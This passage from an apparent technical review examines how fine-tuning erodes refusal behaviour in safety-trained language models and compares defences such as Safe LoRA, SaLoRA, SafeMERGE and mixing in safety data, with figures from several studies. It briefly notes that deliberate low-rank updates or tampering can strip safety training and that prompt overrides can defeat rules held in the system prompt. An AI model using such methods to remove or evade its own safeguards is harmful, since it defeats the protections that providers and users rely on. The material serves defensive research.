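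In automated grading of about 9,000 ChatGPT prompts, safety improved most clearly on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and fell slightly on openly malicious requests about illicit behaviour. Helpfulness on malicious requests rose by a large amount, partly because the scale gives a bare refusal the lowest mark by definition. The human preference is stronger evidence because the reviewers made their own judgements.

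In *Dialectics of Alignment*, Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA add-ons on a single fixed refusal, then used 800 safe and informative answers to train a component that chose between the add-ons. The resulting model still refused almost every request in a test of harmful requests, which gives some idea of why bare refusals are a poor basis for safe and informative answers. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the boundary between answering and refusing but steers refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

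Safe-completions make over-refusal less harmful, since a user who would have been refused may get part of an answer. But the rules remain in the weights. A general warning might suit a worried parent, but the pharmacist still lacks the figures, and providing them would require another round of training or a separate way to supply the hospital's rules.

### Who can switch the rules off

The main argument for keeping rules in the weights is that users cannot easily remove them. If a prompt can tell the model that it works in a hospital, anyone who can edit that prompt can make the same claim. To limit this risk, Zhang and colleagues let only authorised people, such as a customer's safety experts, propose rules. The provider reviews and amends them, and end users never get direct access to the adjustable model.

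Adjustable rules in the system prompt work when the provider runs the model on its own servers and controls that prompt. Users can still try to override the rules during the conversation, so the model also has to learn to give the provider's instructions priority. A provider could train in refusals for the most severe harms and leave only questions like the pharmacist's to adjustable rules. The children's app would then depend on the prompt for its extra caution, but a successful override would not remove the refusals in the weights.

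Anyone who runs a model from downloaded weights controls the prompt, the decoding method and any separate judge, and can leave out all three without any extra work. But removing a refusal from the weights takes at least some further training or direct tampering with the model's internals.

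## Fine-tuning a safety-trained model for a new task

Further training can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals. Suppose a telephone company fine-tunes a safety-trained chat model on harmless questions and answers about network standards. The model gets better at the company's task, but it also starts to answer harmful requests it used to refuse. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported this effect for harmless, commonly used datasets and found that harmful datasets weakened refusals more. People can also use low-rank updates to remove safety training deliberately, but for a firm that customises a model, the usual risk is accidental weakening.

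### How much refusal is lost

*SafeCOMM* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) tested telecom fine-tuning on the chat version of Llama 2 7B. Training on about 600,000 telecom questions raised the model's accuracy on such questions from 29.0% to 38.7%. The share of harmful answers also rose, from 5.0% to 36.7% on general harmful requests and from 2.3% to 28.0% on requests about attacking networks or their users. Two smaller datasets, of 8,000 and 80 questions, had a similar effect.

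They also tested two public telecom models, which gave harmful answers to more than 70% of the general requests. The developers had continued pretraining on telecom text and then taught the models to follow instructions, without any safety examples. These models had probably never learned to refuse, so a firm that adopts one has no earlier protection to restore.

The loss of safety varies widely between datasets and models. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. On Llama 2 7B, the attack success rate rose from 3.0% to 9.7% after training on dialogue summaries, but to 86.7% after training on Alpaca, a set of general instructions. On Llama 3 8B, training on the summaries raised the rate only from 6.4% to 7.3%. The Alpaca figure overstates the danger, because the answers averaged only 2.25 on a harmfulness scale from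 1 to 5.

Removing the task examples that conflict most with safety training does not stop fine-tuning from weakening a model's safety. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) selected the 100 harmless examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety training. Full fine-tuning on them did less damage than fine-tuning on a random 100, but attack success still exceeded 52%.

### Similarity between safety data and task data

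*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews competing explanations for why fine-tuning can weaken safety training. Safety training may affect mainly the first few tokens of an answer or a small share of the weights, or the model may revert to its earlier behaviour because the pretraining data are much larger than the safety data. The outcome may also depend on how closely the task data resemble the safety data.

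Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*. They paired 7,774 harmful requests from BeaverTails with answers from Llama 2's chat version. They ranked these examples by similarity to each task dataset, using the internal states of a model without safety training. They then safety-trained separate Llama 2 base models on the most similar examples, the least similar ones or a random selection, and fine-tuned each model on the task. The table gives the share of harmful answers afterwards.

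| Model and task | Most similar 5,000 | Random 5,000 | Least similar 5,000 | All 7,774 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, general instructions | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% | 32.3% |
| 7B, dialogue summaries | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% | 29.7% |
| 13B, general instructions | 52.8% | 53.3% | 48.7% | 38.0% |
| 13B, dialogue summaries | 80.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% | 53.3% |

Hsiung and colleagues suggest that safety training on data close to the task is too narrow, so the task training easily overwrites it. Their main result is the 10.3-point gap in the last row. But the 13-billion-parameter models trained on similar examples were already less safe before the task training, with 16.7% harmful answers on average, compared with 10.3% for the comparison models. More than half of the gap may therefore have existed before the task training.

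The 7-billion-parameter models started out about equally safe, and their gaps were 5.0 and 3.3 points. The rates imply about 300 test requests, so either gap could be due to chance. However, the least similar examples did better than the most similar in all eight comparisons on harmless tasks, including four with only 1,000 safety examples. Similarity probably matters, but less than the amount of safety data, since using every example beat choosing the least similar 5,000 in every row of the table.

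The result is more useful for choosing between finished models than for discarding safety data. Hsiung and colleagues propose that a company offering fine-tuning compare a customer's data with the safety data used to train each of its models, then pick the model whose safety data is least similar. A firm working with downloaded weights usually can't do this because it doesn't have the original safety data.

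### Where the damage appears

If refusal depended on a few layers, a firm could freeze those layers and train the rest. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on six chat models in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. Their training data included harmful examples, so the results apply most directly to customer datasets that accidentally contain some.

To find where refusal could be restored, researchers ran the original and the damaged model on the same text and copied the original's activations into the damaged model, one layer at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, refusal returned when they copied a layer about halfway up the model's 32 layers. They then froze every layer up to that depth and repeated the training. With enough harmful examples, refusal still disappeared. The damage had moved to the unfrozen layers, and copying now restored refusal only from around layer 27.

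Freezing did help when few of the examples were harmful. With 5% harmful examples in a set of 100, Llama still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests and learned its task. With 15%, it refused only 8% to 14%.

The damaged models still represented some of the difference between harmful and harmless requests. A simple classifier fitted to the original model's activations usually still gave harmful requests higher scores, but the scores had shifted so far that its old cut-off no longer worked. Such a shift may also explain why, in *SaLoRA*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) saw the accuracy of such classifiers fall by more than ten points after training Llama 2 on harmless data, since accuracy at a fixed cut-off can fall even when the model still represents the difference. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that training on harmless mathematics, medical and general data did the most damage in the middle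 to late layers.

### Safe LoRA and SaLoRA

Safe LoRA and SaLoRA both restrict the direction of the task update rather than the layers that can change. Safe LoRA works on a finished LoRA update $\Delta W$ and needs no data. It compares the weights of the chat model with those of the base model it came from:

$$V = W_{\text{chat}} - W_{\text{base}}, \qquad C = \frac{VV^{\top}}{\lVert V\rVert_F}$$

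Multiplying the update $\Delta W$ by $C$ keeps its parts along the directions in which chat training strongly changed the model, and shrinks the rest. For each layer, the method computes the cosine similarity between $\Delta W$ and $C\,\Delta W$. If the similarity is below a threshold, the method replaces $\Delta W$ with $C\,\Delta W$.

Suppose the chat training changed a layer's output with strength 1 along one direction and 0.1 along another. $C$ leaves the first part of an update almost unchanged and multiplies the second by about 0.01. An update of $(3,4)$ becomes roughly $(3,\,0.04)$. The similarity between the two is 0.61, so at a threshold of 0.35 the method keeps the original update. An update of $(1,4)$ becomes roughly $(1,\,0.04)$, and the similarity is only 0.28, so the method replaces it.

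Hsu and colleagues present $C$ as a faster version of an exact projection onto the directions in $V$. But if $V$ is square and has full rank, the exact projection would leave every update unchanged, so the effect of $C$ seems to come from shrinking some directions more than others. Overall shrinkage does not fully explain the effect, because Lee and colleagues found that a projection in the style of Safe LoRA usually restored more refusal than shrinking the update by the same amount.

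SaLoRA acts during training and follows nearly the opposite logic. It starts from about 300 harmful requests with safe answers and records each layer's outputs on them. The 32 strongest directions of those outputs form a matrix $U$, and a fixed module removes them from the task update:

$$\Delta W = (I - UU^{\top})\,BA$$

If the safety outputs all lay along the first direction, an update of $(3,4)$ would become $(0,4)$. Safe LoRA keeps the update close to what chat training changed, while SaLoRA keeps it away from the outputs that harmful requests produce. Both can work because $V$ includes everything the chat model learned, such as following instructions, not only refusal.

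SaLoRA also needs a sample of task data to set the starting values of $A$ and $B$. It learned its task less well than ordinary LoRA when this step was skipped, but with the step it was slightly more accurate than LoRA on commonsense questions. The preparation added about seven minutes to a three-hour training run.

Li and colleagues compared the methods after one pass over Alpaca. The table shows the share of harmful answers with rank-16 updates.

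| Chat model | Before | LoRA | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 23.7% | 15.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 15.7% | 10.1% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 11.7% | 8.5% | 2.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 47.8% | 82.5% | 63.0% | 31.7% |

SaLoRA did far better, but its 300 requests came from the same collection as the test requests, an advantage Safe LoRA did not have. In its own paper, Safe LoRA cut the attack success rate after Alpaca training from 86.7% to 6.7%, a much larger improvement than in this table.

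*CSULoRA*, a less strict successor to Safe LoRA, preserves the part of the update that is consistent with the chat training and weakens the rest without removing it.

### Results under common conditions

The two papers trained different layers, with different ranks, learning rates and numbers of passes, and used different harmful requests and judges. Such differences are typical. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) found that more than 60% of 24 recent defences had been tested on a combination of datasets that was not used to test any of the others.

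Their toolkit tests defences on the same data. In the first results, attack success after fine-tuning on harmless tasks was 12% to 25% for both plain LoRA and Vaccine, which hardens a model before customisation. It reached 39% for Lisa, which reintroduces safety data during task training. But when 30% of the task data was harmful, Lisa was the safest of the three. A defence that works best on heavily contaminated data can therefore be a poor choice for ordinary customisation.

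Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that researchers should check that a fine-tuned model has learned its task before measuring its safety. They fine-tuned four chat models on five harmless datasets for five passes, with four LoRA settings each, and compared plain LoRA with Safe LoRA. The table shows the versions with the highest task accuracy, which a firm would be most likely to use. Each cell gives task accuracy, then the share of 1,840 harmful requests that received a harmful answer.

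| Task and model | Before | LoRA | Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Llama 3.2 1B | 9.7% / 9.4% | 35.8% / 11.2% | 32.7% / 7.2% |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B | 45.9% / 5.1% | 68.5% / 6.9% | 67.8% / 3.2% |
| Mathematics, Qwen3 4B | 57.7% / 27.0% | 72.8% / 8.5% | 79.1% / 6.9% |
| Mathematics, Qwen3 8B | 44.4% / 6.8% | 76.8% / 7.0% | 81.6% / 5.9% |
| Science, Llama 3.2 1B | 26.1% / 9.4% | 55.4% / 10.8% | 47.4% / 8.3% |
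| Science, Llama 3.1 8B | 48.1% / 5.1% | 74.1% / 3.6% | 69.9% / 6.7% |
| Science, Qwen3 4B | 29.5% / 27.0% | 75.3% / 14.2% | 76.8% / 8.3% |
| Science, Qwen3 8B | 23.7% / 6.8% | 77.7% / 5.7% | 75.9% / 9.7% |

Plain LoRA never raised the rate of harmful answers by more than two points in these tests, and it made some models safer. Safe LoRA improved safety in six of the eight cases but made the two larger models less safe on science. It also lowered the accuracy of the Llama models by as much as eight points.

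Harmful answers generally increased during the first two passes and declined later. Li and colleagues stopped after one pass, so they may have tested the models near their worst point. The later decline has no clear explanation yet.

Safety measurements can be misleading after fine-tuning. Some models trained on multiple-choice questions answered harmful requests with a single letter, and the automated judge often marked these answers unsafe. This raised Qwen3 4B's apparent rate of harmful answers to 48.7%. The results also depend on the test requests. After mathematics training, Llama 3.1 8B appeared safer than the original model on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another.

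### Can a firm add a safety adapter?

A LoRA update, often called an adapter, is a separate file, so a firm could try to combine one for safety with one for its task:

$$W' = W + B_{\text{safe}}A_{\text{safe}} + B_{\text{task}}A_{\text{task}}$$

Subtracting either term removes that weight change exactly, but the effects on the model's answers don't simply add. Suppose that, for a harmful request, the safety adapter moves an activation 3 units towards refusal and the task adapter moves it 2 units away. Adding the adapters leaves a shift of 1 unit towards refusal, and averaging them leaves half a unit.

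Task adapters interfere with one another even without a safety adapter. In *Audit Before You Merge* (2026), simply merging four working adapters on Llama 3.1 8B reduced accuracy on school mathematics from 70.7% to 60.3%. Halving the adapters' weights restored accuracy to 70.5%, but a safety adapter at half strength might no longer make the model refuse harmful requests.

In *Enhancing AI Safety Through the Fusion of Low Rank Adapters*, Gudipudi, Vipparla and colleagues (2025) directly varied the weights given to a task adapter and a safety adapter, which they trained on only 10 to 30 examples. With the task adapter alone, 44.2% of answers were highly harmful. Giving the safety adapter 30% of the weight cut this to 32.9%, and giving it 40% cut it to 2.0% but increased over-refusal. The task data were chosen to weaken refusals and had no ordinary business use, so the experiment can't show whether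 a useful skill would have survived. The task adapter also lost weight as the safety adapter gained it, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the safety adapter.

In *LoRI*, Zhang, You and colleagues (2025) merged adapters for safety, mathematics, code and language understanding. Ordinary LoRA adapters lost performance when merged. LoRI reduces interference between adapters by fixing each adapter's $A$ at random values, which makes the input directions of different adapters almost perpendicular, and by training as little as a tenth of $B$. The researchers still warn that adding a safety adapter to a deployed model may not be enough where safety requirements are strict. One reason could be that a real request usually has some component along the input directions of both the safety adapter and the task adapter, so both still affect the answer.

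SafeMERGE, one of the methods in the telecom study, uses Safe LoRA's similarity score to find the layers that deviate most and mixes a safety adapter into only those layers, giving it 10% to 30% of the weight. This restored most of the lost safety and kept almost all of the telecom accuracy. It is the clearest evidence that a safety adapter can work alongside an ordinary task adapter.

These experiments do not test what happens when a firm trains its task adapter on top of a safety adapter and later removes the safety adapter. Performance on the task may by then depend on both. The experiments also do not show whether a combined model resists disguised requests as well as it resists plain ones.

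### Safety training before, during or after customisation

Djuhera and colleagues compared three remedies on the Llama 2 model trained on 600,000 telecom questions.

| Remedy | Timing | Telecom accuracy | Harmful answers, general requests | Harmful answers, telecom requests | What the firm needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 38.7% | 36.7% | 28.0% | – |
| Mixing in safety examples | During | 38.7% | 8.5% | 5.5% | 2,500 safety examples |
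| Safe LoRA | After | 37.3% | 10.2% | 6.5% | Base and chat weights |
| SafeMERGE | After | 38.5% | 6.9% | 3.5% | Base and chat weights, 1,000 safety examples |

Relying on safety training done before customisation is the easiest option for the firm, which needs no safety data of its own, but the protection may not last. Zhang and colleagues found that models safety-trained with ordinary LoRA largely lost that training when they were later trained on a task, and Vaccine's extra hardening brought no clear benefit on harmless data. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Its models were trained to reflect on safety, either only after pretraining or both during and after it, and both versions stayed robust under harmless fine-tuning. However, only the model's original developer can add such training.

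Mixing in safety examples requires refusal data and control of the training run. The examples need not come from the firm's own field, since Djuhera and colleagues used the public set from Bianchi and colleagues. The number of examples also matters. Hsu and colleagues reported that mixing barely helped on Alpaca, but they seem to have added only ten safety examples to about 50,000 others. Hsiung and colleagues added 3% safety examples. In the models whose original safety data was least similar to the fine-tuning data, harmful answers then fell from 39.7% to 17.3% on general instructions and from 35.7% to 2.0% on dialogue summaries. Adding the examples had a much larger effect than similarity did.

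Repair after customisation suits a firm that has only a finished model, for example because it uses a third party's adapter. Safe LoRA cannot help if the developer never released the base weights. DPO on the customised model needs preference data from the firm's own field, which Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues say is often unavailable (*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, 2026). Their method instead writes the original model's refusal direction into the customised weights, without further training. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) describes a way to repair a finished adapter that needs neither task data nor safety data at deployment.

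For a firm that runs its own training, mixing in safety examples is the most sensible default. It did not reduce accuracy in the telecom test, and it doesn't require the base weights or a threshold. SaLoRA needs fewer safety examples, but the evidence for its advantage comes from a test that resembled its own data.

The firm needs a test set even for methods that require no training data, because it has to check the result and, with Safe LoRA, choose the threshold. A test set of general harmful requests may not cover the dangers of a particular field, so Djuhera and colleagues had telecom experts write 125 harmful requests for theirs.
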